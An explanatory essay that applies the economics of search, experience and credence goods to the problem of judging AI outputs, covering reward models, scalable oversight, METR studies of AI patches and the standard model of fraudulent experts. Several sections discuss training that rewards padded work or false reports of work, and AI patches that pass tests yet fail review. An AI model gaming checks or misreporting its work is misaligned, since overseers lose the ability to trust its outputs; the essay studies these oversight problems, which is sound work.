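# Search, experience and credence goods as a model of why AI outputs are hard to evaluate

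## Search, experience and credence goods, and the problem of judging AI work

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a search good by inspecting it before use, and an experience good only after using it. Even after using a credence good, the buyer cannot tell without help how good it was or whether it was what she needed. The classification grew out of work on advertising and consumer fraud in the 1970s, and economists have since applied it to car repair, medicine, taxi rides and software. People who supervise AI systems face a similar difficulty, because they have to score work whose faults may become visible to them immediately, months later, or never.

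### Nelson's distinction

Phillip Nelson, an economist at Binghamton, first distinguished search qualities from experience qualities in "Information and Consumer Behavior" (1970). He restated the distinction in "Advertising as Information" (1974), where search qualities are those a consumer can determine by inspecting a brand before buying it, and experience qualities are those she cannot. His example of a search quality is the style of a dress, which a shopper can see on the rack. His example of an experience quality is the taste of a brand of canned tuna, which she can't judge until she has bought and opened the tin.

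The difference mattered to Nelson because it changes what a seller gains by lying. If an advertisement misdescribes a dress, the shopper sees the mismatch in the shop and can leave. The seller can profit only from an exaggeration small enough that she may buy the dress anyway to avoid another trip. The tuna buyer finds out after she has paid, and her main sanction is to stop buying. Her best strategy, on Nelson's account, is to try a fixed number of brands and stay with the best of them. Buyers therefore learn almost nothing from claims about the quality of an experience good, because the maker of the worst stomach remedy has as much reason as the maker of the best to call its product the most soothing. Nelson argued that buyers attend to how heavily a brand advertises, partly because the brands that win repeat purchases gain most from being remembered.

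If that argument is right, makers of experience goods should advertise more. Leahy (2005), in *Search And Experience Goods*, checked this against American figures for 1972. National-brand newspaper advertising averaged 0.43 per cent of sales across eight groups of experience goods (including food, drugs and cars) and 0.11 per cent across five groups of search goods (including clothing and furniture). But individual groups varied widely. Tobacco alone stood at 1.6 per cent, and lawn and garden supplies, nominally search goods, were above five of the eight experience groups. The distinction seems to reflect a real difference in how sellers behave, but only loosely.

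### Darby and Karni's addition

In Nelson's account, buyers always find out a good's quality eventually. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added qualities that a buyer may never find out about, and called them credence qualities because she has to take them on trust. Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton (2014), in *Credence Services*, quote Darby and Karni's descriptions of these qualities as "expensive to judge even after purchase" and as ones that "cannot be evaluated in normal use". Under both descriptions, judgement may still be possible. For example, a motorist who doubts a repair could pay a second mechanic to take the brakes apart, though she seldom will.

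The outcome of an expert's work does not show whether the work was right. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Winand Emons, 1997) gives everyday examples. Brake shoes that a mechanic changes too early work just as well as ones changed on time, and a patient who loses a healthy appendix ends up in the same state as one who loses a diseased appendix. A wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up may still ache later, so a toothache does not prove that the dentist neglected anything.

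### Two meanings of "credence good"

Economists use the term "credence good" in two senses that are easy to confuse. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) traces both to Darby and Karni's paper.

In one sense of the term, a credence good is one whose benefit the buyer can observe without knowing what she needed. The survey *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) makes this the core of its definition, and repair is the standard case. Suppose a car breaks down and needs only an adjustment to the motor, though a new engine would also get it running. If the car still does not run after the repair, the owner knows that the problem remains. If it does run, she cannot tell whether she bought the right repair or far more than she needed, and she may not even be able to tell whether the mechanic did the work on the bill.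 A wine drinker, by contrast, always values a better bottle more, and she knows which one she prefers once she knows the prices and tastes. The car owner gains nothing from a repair beyond the sufficient one, and she does not know which repair is sufficient, so a dishonest mechanic can do too little, do too much, or charge for work he never did.

In the other sense the buyer knows exactly what she wants and cannot observe whether she got it. Organic food is the usual example. Dulleck and colleagues also mention low-emission electricity and tuna caught by methods that spare dolphins. These are facts about how a product came into being, and they leave no trace that the buyer could notice at the table or the socket. She observes neither the quality that the seller supplied nor any benefit from it. (Nelson's tin of tuna turns up on both sides of the classification: its taste is an experience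 quality, and the manner of the catch is a credence quality.)

The two senses differ in how much evidence the buyer eventually gets. After a repair, she learns only whether the problem persists, which reveals gross failure but not unnecessary work or false billing. With organic food, she never learns whether it was organic.

Both situations occur with AI systems. Someone who asks a language model to fix a broken program is in the position of the car owner. They can run the program to check that the fix works, but a needlessly long fix may run as well as a neat one. Someone who asks for a summary based on a full reading of forty documents is closer to the buyer of organic food, because the model might produce much the same summary from ten, and no comparable test of the finished summary would show whether it had read them all. Dulleck and colleagues use the repair sense in their model and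 experiment, so applying their results about mechanics to claims about how a piece of work was produced requires a separate argument.

### Attributes and degrees

Sorting whole goods into classes causes problems. Leahy had to run one of his tests in two versions because the newspaper figures combined jewelry, watches and silverware, and Nelson had classed watches as experience goods and the other two as search goods. Nelson himself had written of "qualities", and *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), a survey of the theory, proposes applying the concepts to attributes instead of goods, which it says removes the difficulty altogether.

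A single restaurant dinner has search, experience and credence attributes. Lantzy and colleagues note that a diner can read the price of a dish before ordering, can judge the taste only by eating, and cannot confirm even afterwards that the kitchen used organic ingredients. There is some evidence that this mixture is common outside restaurants. *The Effect of Attribute Qualities on Consumer Decision Making* (1991) reports empirical support for all three qualities among the attributes of a single complex service. Economists who call a whole product a credence good usually mean that its most important attributes are credence attributes. For example, a patient can time how long the doctor kept her waiting, but she cannot assess the diagnosis, which is what she came for.

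Economists and marketers now mostly treat the classes as a continuum. Darby and Karni's own word, "expensive", already suggests one, since expense comes in degrees. Some qualities can be judged at a glance, some take a week of use, and others take a laboratory or a second expert. Nobody currently knows how to check the qualities at the far end. Where a quality falls depends on who is judging it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that a patient with medical training may face no credence problem.

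People still judge credence attributes. Lantzy and colleagues analysed 158 Yelp reviews of doctors, mechanics, hair stylists, masseuses and house cleaners. The reviews of doctors and mechanics contained more discussion of credence attributes and more unsupported claims than the others. A reviewer can report that the doctor arrived three minutes early, but she may well also praise the doctor's grasp of recent medical research with no comparable fact to support it. Readers seem partly aware of the problem, since participants in the team's first experiment found credence claims less credible than experience claims.

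The theory of credence goods, however, assumes that buyers are more than partly aware of what they cannot judge, and that they act accordingly. Lantzy and colleagues remark that this assumption appears to be untested. It matters a good deal for AI, because one method of training models relies on asking people which answer is better.

### Ratings, checks and reward

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. This training alone produces a model that imitates text fluently but may not do what a user asks. To make its answers more useful, developers need to score its outputs and train it to increase that score, which is called the reward.

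One source of reward is human opinion. People read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers collect many thousands of such choices and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict them. A common way of doing this gives each answer a number, *r*, and assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

If the two scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being chosen, and if A's score is one point higher, A is chosen about 73 per cent of the time. Once the reward model predicts the recorded choices reasonably well, it can score new answers without a person reading them. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model to make higher-scoring answers more probable. This way of training on human ratings is often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

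The formula has no term for whether an answer is true or would have worked. An answer's quality affects the reward only by affecting the rater's choice. A rater who only reads two answers side by side and picks one is like the shopper looking at the dress. She judges what inspection reveals and guesses at the rest from signs such as tone, length and apparent care. Some raters also run the code or look up the references, which can reveal hidden qualities but takes time and adds to wages. Still, the reward cannot track qualities that the rater can neither observe nor correctly infer, except where they happen to correlate with something she can observe.

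Automatic checks are the other main source of reward. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compare the model's final answer with it and return a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For software tasks, the program can run a set of tests and reward the model when they pass. A confident tone has no effect on these checks, but they score only the attributes that somebody thought to include. A solution can reach the right number through a faulty step, and a program can pass every test but fail on an input that the tests left out.

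Many tasks have neither a competent rater nor a reliable check. A manager without legal training cannot easily rate a long contract analysis, and an open research question has no answer key. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot fully judge unaided. Proposals include giving the rater an AI assistant that points out flaws, splitting a large task into pieces small enough to judge, and having two models argue opposite sides before a judge. The definition of a credence good also includes the condition "unaided", so in economists' terms, scalable oversight is a search for ways to judge credence attributes.

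### From the garage to the model

The economic model can be applied to AI by treating the evaluator as the buyer, the AI model as the expert, and reward as payment. The evaluator is whoever or whatever judges the output, such as a paid rater, a customer, an auditor, an automatic test or another model. Training reinforces whatever satisfies evaluators who cannot see what lies behind an answer, much as a garage earns money from whatever satisfies customers who cannot check the repair. If the likeness holds, fifty years of research on dishonest experts such as mechanics may help to predict which faults training will leave in place and which remedies will remove them.

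The credence-goods model is still an analogy when applied to AI, and each use of it needs testing. In the model of Dulleck and colleagues, the seller learns what quality the customer needs and then decides what to supply, so poor service is a choice that better incentives can change. A language model, however, may give a poor answer because it lacks the ability to give a better one. Changing incentives does not fix such a mistake, and an evaluator who cannot judge the answer may also be unable to tell whether a poor one is a mistake or fraud.

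Reward also differs from a mechanic's fee. The mechanic keeps the fee and weighs it against the cost of parts and labour, whereas the training algorithm uses reward to change the model. This can make the model more likely to pad its work or report it falsely, without anything that resembles a decision to cheat. After training ends, the model may keep producing the kind of answer that earned high scores, even though nobody is scoring it any longer.

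The model fits AI development least well on the buyer's side. In the garage example, one person decides whether to trade, pays the bill and drives the car. In AI development, different people commonly fill these roles. A rater supplies the judgement that becomes reward, and someone else, perhaps a year later, relies on the output and bears the loss if it is bad. The customer in the economic model can also refuse to trade when she expects fraud, and that threat is a large part of what keeps sellers honest, whereas a rater shown two answers usually has to pick one.

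## Which qualities of an AI output can be checked before use, after use or not at all

A single AI output, like a restaurant dinner, can have search, experience and credence attributes, so an evaluator has to classify each attribute separately.

### A sorting procedure

An attribute of an AI output can be sorted by listing the checks a particular evaluator could run, with the money, time and skill each one takes, and then asking when she would learn of a defect if she ran only the checks she has the resources to run. It is a search attribute if she would learn before relying on the output, an experience attribute if she would learn by using it, and a credence attribute otherwise.

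The procedure should include the cost of each check, because a check can reveal a defect only if someone runs it. Roughly, a check is worth running when it costs less than *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that it finds a defect and *L* is the loss that finding the defect would prevent. A tenant might reasonably pay a lawyer to read an AI-drafted lease, but not an AI-drafted birthday invitation. However, people estimate *p* partly from the defects they have found before, so someone who never checks may keep believing that there are few defects to find.

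An evaluator also has to work out whether the output caused a bad result. If a shop adopts an AI-written pricing plan and its sales then fall, the cause may be a new competitor rather than the plan. Unless the owner can rule out the competitor, using the plan has taught her little about its quality.

### A software patch

Suppose an online shop asks an AI system for a patch (a change to existing code) to its checkout page, and the shop's only programmer has to decide whether to install it.

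She can find out within minutes whether the new code compiles (whether the computer can turn it into a program that runs) and whether it passes the shop's tests. Both are search attributes, and checking them takes almost no effort.

Most shops find out whether the page can handle the busiest day of the year only when that day comes, which makes this an experience attribute. The programmer could find out earlier by simulating heavy traffic, but a realistic simulation takes work and a small shop may prefer to wait. If the page fails an hour into the winter sale, she will know, and she can probably trace the failure to the patch from the server's records.

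Now suppose the patch runs to 400 lines when 40 would have done, which economists would call overtreatment. The page works and customers notice nothing. A good programmer may spot the excess if she spends an afternoon reading the code, so for her it can still be a search attribute. The shop's owner can't check the code himself because he doesn't program. Using the page won't reveal the excess to him either, because the effect is slightly slower repairs over the following years and he has no 40-line version to compare.

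A rare fault is harder to place. Suppose the patch charges a customer twice whenever two people buy the last item at the same instant, and this happens once in a million purchases. If a fault occurs with probability *q* at each use, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* uses is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

A shop with 10,000 purchases a year has about a 1 per cent chance of encountering the fault that year, so a year without complaints is almost no evidence that the fault is absent. A retailer with three million purchases has about a 95 per cent chance. The fault is therefore close to a credence attribute for the small shop and an experience attribute for the large retailer, if a customer complains and somebody traces the complaint to its source.

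### What a developer can train on

The class of an attribute limits how a developer can reward it. For a search attribute, the developer can use an automatic check. If nobody can program one, as with the politeness of an error message, the developer can use ratings from a person who can see what she is scoring.

The developer needs an observed outcome to judge an experience attribute, so somebody has to use the output, wait, record what happened and report it to the developer. In the shop's case, the company that trained the model would have to hear about the crash, and it probably never will. User ratings provide some of this information, but a user who rates the patch on the day she receives it can't yet know how it will perform during the winter sale.

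Raters can only give opinions on credence attributes, because they can't check them before or after use. A developer can train a model on a rater's guess about whether a patch hides a rare fault, but the reward then depends on whatever shaped that guess. Replacing the rater with a second language model can make opinions much cheaper, but the second model is also guessing unless it knows or can check something the rater can't.

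### Proofs, medical advice, policy and research

A mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean is almost entirely a search good. A program can verify every step before anyone relies on the result, and a developer can reward the proofs that pass. A person still has to read the formal statement to check that it means what the mathematician intended. If the proof is in ordinary prose, a specialist has to read all of it, which can take months. Using either kind of proof does little to reveal errors, because mathematicians can cite a false theorem for years without noticing a problem.

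When medical advice includes a drug, a pharmacist can check beforehand that the dose falls within published limits, which is a search attribute. The patient can see afterward whether she recovers, as with an experience good. But whether she needed the drug is a credence attribute for her, because many complaints clear up untreated and she cannot have the same illness again without the drug to compare. A hospital with thousands of records can compare groups of patients and learn how good the advice is on average, which gives AI developers an outcome to train on, though a slow and noisy one.

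Policy recommendations are harder to evaluate. Suppose an AI system advises a city to charge drivers for entering the centre. An official can check the arithmetic and the sources before the council votes, and two years later she can count the cars. But she can't observe what would have happened in those two years without the charge, or with cheaper buses instead. Comparing the city with others may help, but whether the charge was the best policy available remains largely a matter of opinion.

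A reader can count a research paper's pages and rerun its code before she relies on the result. Some years later, she may learn whether other researchers could build on it. She can only ask experts whether the question was worth asking and whether the authors chose their data for good reasons, and experts disagree. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run its review again.

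### Passing the tests and failing the review

If developers train models mostly on attributes that programs can score, the models may do well on those attributes and worse on the rest. *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) reports a gap of this kind. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 programming tasks to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, set up as an agent, meaning a language model that can run commands and work through a task in many steps. The tasks came from two large open-source projects and had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours each on average.

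METR scored the agent's code with tests that those developers had written and that the agent could not see. The code passed in 38 per cent of attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches and judged that the project could not accept any of them as they stood, although four had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not fully do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

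One task called for a function that slices text without cutting an emoji in half. The agent's version did the same thing as the human one but was longer, because the agent had duplicated a calculation that the project already had a function for and added redundant checks. The tests could not detect this problem, which is the same as the one in the 400-line patch but on a smaller scale.

The study is weaker evidence about credence attributes than it may seem. Any programmer who looks can see that documentation is missing, and a program can catch most formatting faults. These are search attributes that the tests didn't cover. METR's result therefore suggests that passing one check is little evidence about qualities it doesn't cover, even those that are easy to check. The sample is also small, both projects have unusually high standards, and METR's staff judged the patches themselves instead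 of asking the projects' maintainers, who decide what enters the code.

For a larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written patches. (A PR, or pull request, is a patch proposed to a project.) Most of the patches had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them, so METR adjusted the scale to count 68 per cent approval as 100 per cent. On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' approval rate for the AI patches was about 24 percentage points below the automatic pass rate, and they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

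Maintainers rejected some patches for style, and others because they found that the patch broke other code or did not solve the problem. Each agent had one attempt and, unlike a human developer, could not revise its work after criticism. METR does not claim that the agents could not do better. The newest model in the comparison dates from late 2025, so the gap may well have changed since.

Specialists accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches that their own projects had already accepted, which is a reason for caution about using opinion as a source of reward. But they rated about 85 per cent of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptance, which suggests that they disagreed with past decisions mostly over final details.

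Programmers can test code, but nobody has a test for what matters most in research. Kirgis and colleagues took the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credit and access to powerful processors for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

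The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and criticized them for hand-picked or artificial data and conclusions that did not follow. One agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

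Even here, the agents did not get all the checkable qualities right and all the uncheckable ones wrong. Both papers ran over the conference's nine-page limit, which anyone can check by counting. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the finished papers hid or misrepresented experiments to make the results look better. The agents seem to have failed through poor judgement rather than dishonesty, so the comparison with a dishonest mechanic does not fit them well.

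Two papers is a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The team discloses that some of its core members are publicly sceptical that AI research will soon accelerate on its own. In a repeat of one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, but the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

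The agents could also consult AI reviewers. The reviewer built into their setup never recommended acceptance, and many of its criticisms matched those of the human experts. A reliable AI reviewer would give developers a reward signal for research quality, which they currently lack. But since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues cannot say whether this reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything.

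### Calling AI a credence good

Some economists have classed AI as a whole as a credence good. In *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) asked 1,263 people to guess how many dots an image contained, with an algorithm's estimate to help. The images held roughly 900 to 3,100 dots, too many to count in the 60 seconds allowed. The algorithm guessed far too low because it counted small areas near the edges, where the dots were sparse. Biermann and colleagues found that people could not verify the algorithm's quality, and argued that algorithms therefore show traits of a credence good.

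*Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), a later version of the paper, says more cautiously that one might consider such advice a credence good, because the result depends heavily on the task and setting. In the experiment, the quality of the advice was hidden because the experimenters withheld the correct answers. When they revealed the answer after each of the 16 rounds, people guessed better, and the advice behaved more like an experience good. Part of the gain may have come from people using the last correct answer as a starting point for the next guess. Explaining how the algorithm worked made people follow it less but did not improve their guesses.

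The economics blog post *Information asymmetry, adverse selection, and large language models* (2024) claims more broadly that language models are credence goods for most non-experts. A user sees the answer only after asking, as with an experience good, but she may still be unable to judge it.

Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, a preprint that has not passed peer review, take this as their premise and ask what AI firms would then choose to build. In their model, two firms compete, and each offers either a basic system or a more reliable one. The reliable system makes fewer errors, which is worth *v* to each user. It is also slower, which costs each user *ℓ*, and the firm pays *c* more per user to run it, plus a fixed sum to develop it. The firm can buy a truthful certificate of quality, but only a fraction *λ* of users understand it. The rest give reliability no weight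 when they choose. On average, then, users see the reliable system as better by

*λv* − *ℓ*,

although each would really gain *v* − *ℓ* from it.

Suppose that *v* is 10, *ℓ* is 2, *c* is 1, and a quarter of users understand the certificate. The reliable system is worth 8 more to each user and costs only 1 more to run. But the average user sees an advantage of only 0.5, which is less than the extra cost, so a firm would earn less by offering the reliable system even if development were free. Zhang and colleagues call this outcome a quality trap. For some range of development costs, the only stable result is that both firms sell the basic system, although society would be better off if one sold the reliable system. Firms could spend more on certificates to raise *λ*, but this may not be profitable. Making firms liable for errors shrinks the range of development costs over which it can be stable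 for both to sell the basic system.

The model shows that a trap is possible under these assumptions, but it includes no data on whether real AI markets are in one. It also depends less on the credence idea than the paper's title suggests, because users choose once and cannot switch. Reliability would therefore go unrewarded even if every user discovered the errors a week later. Zhang and colleagues defend leaving out such learning by arguing that users often cannot diagnose AI errors, which a sceptic would dispute.

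### Everyday use

People can judge many AI outputs well, which is a reasonable objection to the claim that these outputs are hard to evaluate. Zhang and colleagues accept that many uses are low-stakes or easy to check. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted conversations by topic and found that writing was the main use for work. About two-thirds of those writing messages were requests to change existing text, according to a summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. An office worker who asks for a shorter version of her own email can read the result and see whether she likes it. Programming, the source of the most careful evidence above, accounted for only 4.2 per cent of messages in June 2025.

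People also learn something from use. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants faced a pool of AI systems of unknown quality. Over time, they adjusted how much they relied on the systems in the right direction, but not enough. They used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common.

These findings count against calling AI a credence good without qualification, but they do not make credence attributes rare. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 49 per cent of ChatGPT messages asked for information or advice, and people often ask questions because they do not know the answer. Even an editing request can have a credence attribute. Translation counts as changing existing text, but a user who cannot read the target language cannot judge the result. Similarly,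 a paid rater who scores the edit to the office worker's email for training does not know what she meant it to say, although she does.

A count of messages also gives an email the same weight as a lawsuit. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 153 Reddit posts by people without legal training who had used AI for real legal problems. A minority reported verifying the advice, for instance by comparing several models' answers or by asking other Reddit users before acting. Far more posts mentioned no check. Some of those writers may have checked without saying so, and people who post on Reddit may not be typical. But many of the posters would have struggled to judge the advice even after acting on it. A tenant who accepts her landlord's offer because a chatbot recommended it will see the money arrive but will not find out what a court would have awarded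 her.

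## The standard model of a dishonest expert and an uninformed buyer

A buyer who cannot judge an expert's work may still be able to judge his incentives. If she knows that a mechanic earns more from a new engine than from a small adjustment, she has a reason to doubt him when he recommends the engine. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 survey presents a model of when knowing an expert's incentives is enough to keep him honest. It has become the standard model of credence goods, and much of the later theory changes its assumptions.

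The survey opens with the everyday advice that when a mechanic says he has to replace a part, the car's owner should ask him to put the old one in her trunk. He then can't easily bill her for a replacement he never made, and if she knows what a worn part looks like, she can check that the old one needed replacing. But the advice fails if she can't tell an oil filter from an air filter, or can't be sure that the part came from her car.

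### The steps of the model

The buyer's car has a problem that is either minor or major. She knows only that it is major with probability *h*. A cheap treatment costs the expert *c* and fixes only a minor problem. An expensive treatment costs him *C* and fixes either problem. A working car is worth *v* to the buyer, which is more than *C*, and a broken car is worth nothing.

The model then runs as follows:

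1. The expert posts two prices, *p* for the cheap treatment and *P* for the expensive one.
2. The buyer sees the prices and decides whether to visit him. A visit costs her *d*, which covers her time and a fee for the diagnosis.
3. The expert examines the car and learns, without error, which problem it has.
4. He recommends a treatment. In some versions of the model, the buyer can now refuse and go elsewhere.
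5. He carries out one of the two treatments and charges one of the two prices.

The buyer never sees the diagnosis, but she knows *h*, *v* and the expert's two costs. This lets her work out what a profit-seeking expert would do at any pair of prices, and so decide whether to visit.

### Four outcomes and three kinds of fraud

The value of the treatment to the buyer, before she pays, depends on what she needed and what she got.

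| | She needed the cheap treatment | She needed the expensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **She got the cheap treatment** | *v* (the car works) | 0 (the car does not work) |
| **She got the expensive treatment** | *v* (the car works) | *v* (the car works) |

The car works in three of the four cells, and the buyer is satisfied in all three but cannot tell them apart. She learns the truth only in the top right cell, where she can conclude from the broken car that the problem was major and the treatment cheap.

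Two kinds of fraud correspond to cells of the table. Undertreatment is the top right cell, where the buyer needed the expensive treatment and got the cheap one. Overtreatment is the bottom left cell, where the expert spends *C* on a problem he could have fixed for *c*.

Overcharging doesn't appear in the table because it concerns the bill. The expert carries out the cheap treatment and charges *P*. If the buyer needed only the cheap treatment, nobody has wasted parts or labour, and the fraud only moves money from her to the expert. It can still do wider harm if high bills lead people to put off their next repair or check-up.

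A dishonest expert would rather overcharge than overtreat, because both bring in *P* but overcharging costs him only *c*. He therefore has a reason to do unnecessary work only when something prevents him from billing for work he hasn't done. This weakens the advice about the old part. A mechanic who has to hand over an old part may stop billing for replacements he hasn't made and start replacing good parts, and an owner who can't recognise a good part won't notice.

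### The four assumptions

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's main result depends on four assumptions about the market.

*Homogeneity* means that all buyers have the same probability of a major problem and place the same value on a repair. *Commitment* means that a buyer who has received a diagnosis must accept treatment from the same expert. This is roughly true when diagnosis is most of the work. Once a mechanic has opened the gearbox to find the fault, it makes little sense for the car's owner to have it closed and drive elsewhere.

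*Liability* means that the expert cannot supply the cheap treatment when the buyer needs the expensive one. This is stronger than a right to sue, because the model rules out undertreatment entirely. *Verifiability* means that the buyer can observe and prove which treatment she received, though not whether she needed it, so the expert cannot charge for the expensive treatment after supplying the cheap one.

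Liability prevents undertreatment and verifiability prevents overcharging, but neither prevents overtreatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer argue that no rule could prevent it directly, because the buyer doesn't detect it. Only prices can remove the expert's reason to overtreat.

In this model, the market solves the problem of the fraudulent expert at no cost if homogeneity and commitment hold, along with liability, verifiability or both. Every buyer gets the cheapest treatment that fixes her problem, without inspectors or second diagnoses. The proof for liability differs from the proof for verifiability.

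### Why equal markups keep the expert honest

Suppose that only verifiability holds. The expert has to bill for the treatment he carries out, so he earns *p* − *c* on a cheap treatment and *P* − *C* on an expensive one. If the expensive treatment has the larger markup, he gives it to everybody. If the cheap one has the larger markup, everybody gets that instead, including the people whose cars it won't fix. He has no financial reason to ignore his diagnosis only when the two markups are equal:

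*P* − *C* = *p* − *c*.

He also has a reason to choose such prices. Buyers can do the same calculation, and they will pay less to an expert whom they expect to mistreat them. Suppose he is the only expert in town. He can set prices that leave the buyer just willing to visit, so his profit is everything that the trade is worth after costs. On average, this comes to

- *v* − *d* − *C* if he always supplies the expensive treatment,
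- (1 − *h*)*v* − *d* − *c* if he always supplies the cheap one,
- *v* − *d* − *c* − *h*(*C* − *c*) if he supplies whichever one the buyer needs.

Honest treatment earns the monopolist (1 − *h*)(*C* − *c*) more than the always-expensive policy, which is the money he would have spent on unnecessary work. It earns him *h*(*v* − *C* + *c*) more than the always-cheap policy, which is the value of fixing the major problems minus the extra cost of fixing them. Both differences are positive, so he posts equal markups. With two or more experts, competition pushes both prices down to cost, so the markups are equal at zero and the buyer keeps the gains from honest treatment.

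At equal markups, the expert earns the same whatever he does, so he has no reason either to cheat or to be honest. In the proof, Dulleck and Kerschbamer therefore assume that an indifferent expert supplies the appropriate treatment, and that everyone knows this. Without this assumption, the model has other stable outcomes. For example, buyers might believe that experts who post equal markups mistreat people on purpose. They would then avoid those experts, and nobody would gain by posting such prices. Dulleck and Kerschbamer consider these outcomes implausible, and note that a small feeling of guilt about mistreating customers would have the same effect as their assumption.

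It is reasonable to assume that most mechanics will be honest when they have nothing to gain by cheating. This assumption is harder to apply to AI training, where rewarding two outputs equally gives the model no incentive to produce the honest one. The equal-markup result shows that the right prices can remove a reason to cheat, but the expert's honesty has to come from something else.

The proof for liability doesn't need this assumption. If the buyer can't observe the treatment, the expert will always charge the higher of his two prices. His income is then the same whichever treatment he provides, and liability requires the treatment to work, so he earns most by supplying the cheapest one that does. Buyers know they will never pay the lower price, so the higher price is in effect a flat fee. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of health maintenance organizations, American bodies that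 provide medical care to their members for a fixed fee. They concede that patients often complain of undertreatment by these organizations, some of which have obtained relief from liability.

If both safeguards hold, the markup on the cheap treatment can be equal to or larger than the markup on the expensive one. Taxi fares come close to this. The meter records the trip, which gives verifiability, and the passenger pays only on arrival, which gives liability. The driver may still be tempted to take a long route, but a fixed starting charge reduces that temptation because he earns the charge again with each new passenger.

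### A worked example

The numbers in Dulleck and colleagues' 2011 experiment illustrate this with simple arithmetic. The problem is major with probability 0.5, a treatment that works is worth 10 to the buyer, and the two treatments cost the seller 2 and 6. Diagnosis is free. If the buyer declines to trade, she and the seller each receive an outside option of 1.6. Prices are whole numbers from 1 to 11.

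Honest treatment costs the seller 4 on average, so an honest trade creates a surplus of 6. Both sides could gain from trading, because the two outside options add up to only 3.2.

With neither safeguard, the seller supplies the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. The treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 to the buyer on average. She gets 1.6 if she does not trade, so she will pay 3 but not 4. At a price of 3, the seller earns 1 after costs, which is less than the 1.6 he gets without trading, so no trade takes place. Fractional prices would not help, because trading the cheap treatment creates only 5 − 2 = 3 in total, less than the 3.2 the two get without trading.

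With liability, the buyer can count on a treatment that works. She will pay up to 8.4, so the seller charges 8. His costs average 4, so he earns 4 and she keeps 2. Half the time, he charges the price of the expensive treatment for a cheap one. This is overcharging by definition, but she expected to pay 8 either way and is better off than if she had stayed at home.

With verifiability, the seller can choose among three kinds of price list. If the cheap treatment has the larger markup, the buyer knows she will always get it, so she pays at most 3 and he earns 1. If the expensive treatment has the larger markup, she knows she will always get that one, so she pays at most 8 and he earns 2. If the markups are equal, the two prices differ by 4, as the costs do. At prices of 6 and 10, the buyer pays 8 on average and keeps 2. At 7 and 11, she would keep only 1, so she would stay away. The seller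 therefore posts 6 and 10 and earns 4 whichever treatment he supplies.

A small price change can undo this arrangement. With the cheap treatment priced at 6 and the expensive one at 10, a buyer who trades gains 2 on average. If the seller lowers the expensive price to 9, the cheap treatment has the larger markup, so he always supplies it and she loses 1 on average. If he raises the expensive price to 11, he always supplies the expensive treatment, and she again loses 1. If his costs differ slightly from what she believes, even unchanged prices could lead him to always supply one treatment.

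A buyer with a major problem gains nothing even at prices of 6 and 10, because she pays 10 for a repair that is worth 10 to her. She agrees to trade because she has to decide before the diagnosis, when she might need only the cheap repair. If the outside option were worth nothing and prices had no upper limit, the same reasoning would give prices of 8 and 12. Liu, Rasch and colleagues (2025), in *The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services*, explain why the expensive treatment can cost more than it is worth to the buyer. Equal markups keep the price of the cheap treatment below its value to her, which leaves her with a gain that the seller can take back by charging more for the expensive treatment.

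With both safeguards, the seller could also charge 7 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the expensive one, or 8 for either. The buyer still pays 8 on average. At 7 and 9, the seller earns 5 on the cheap treatment and 3 on the expensive one, so he prefers to provide the cheap one, and liability stops him from doing so when it won't work. At these prices, his honesty no longer depends on what he does when he is indifferent between the two treatments.

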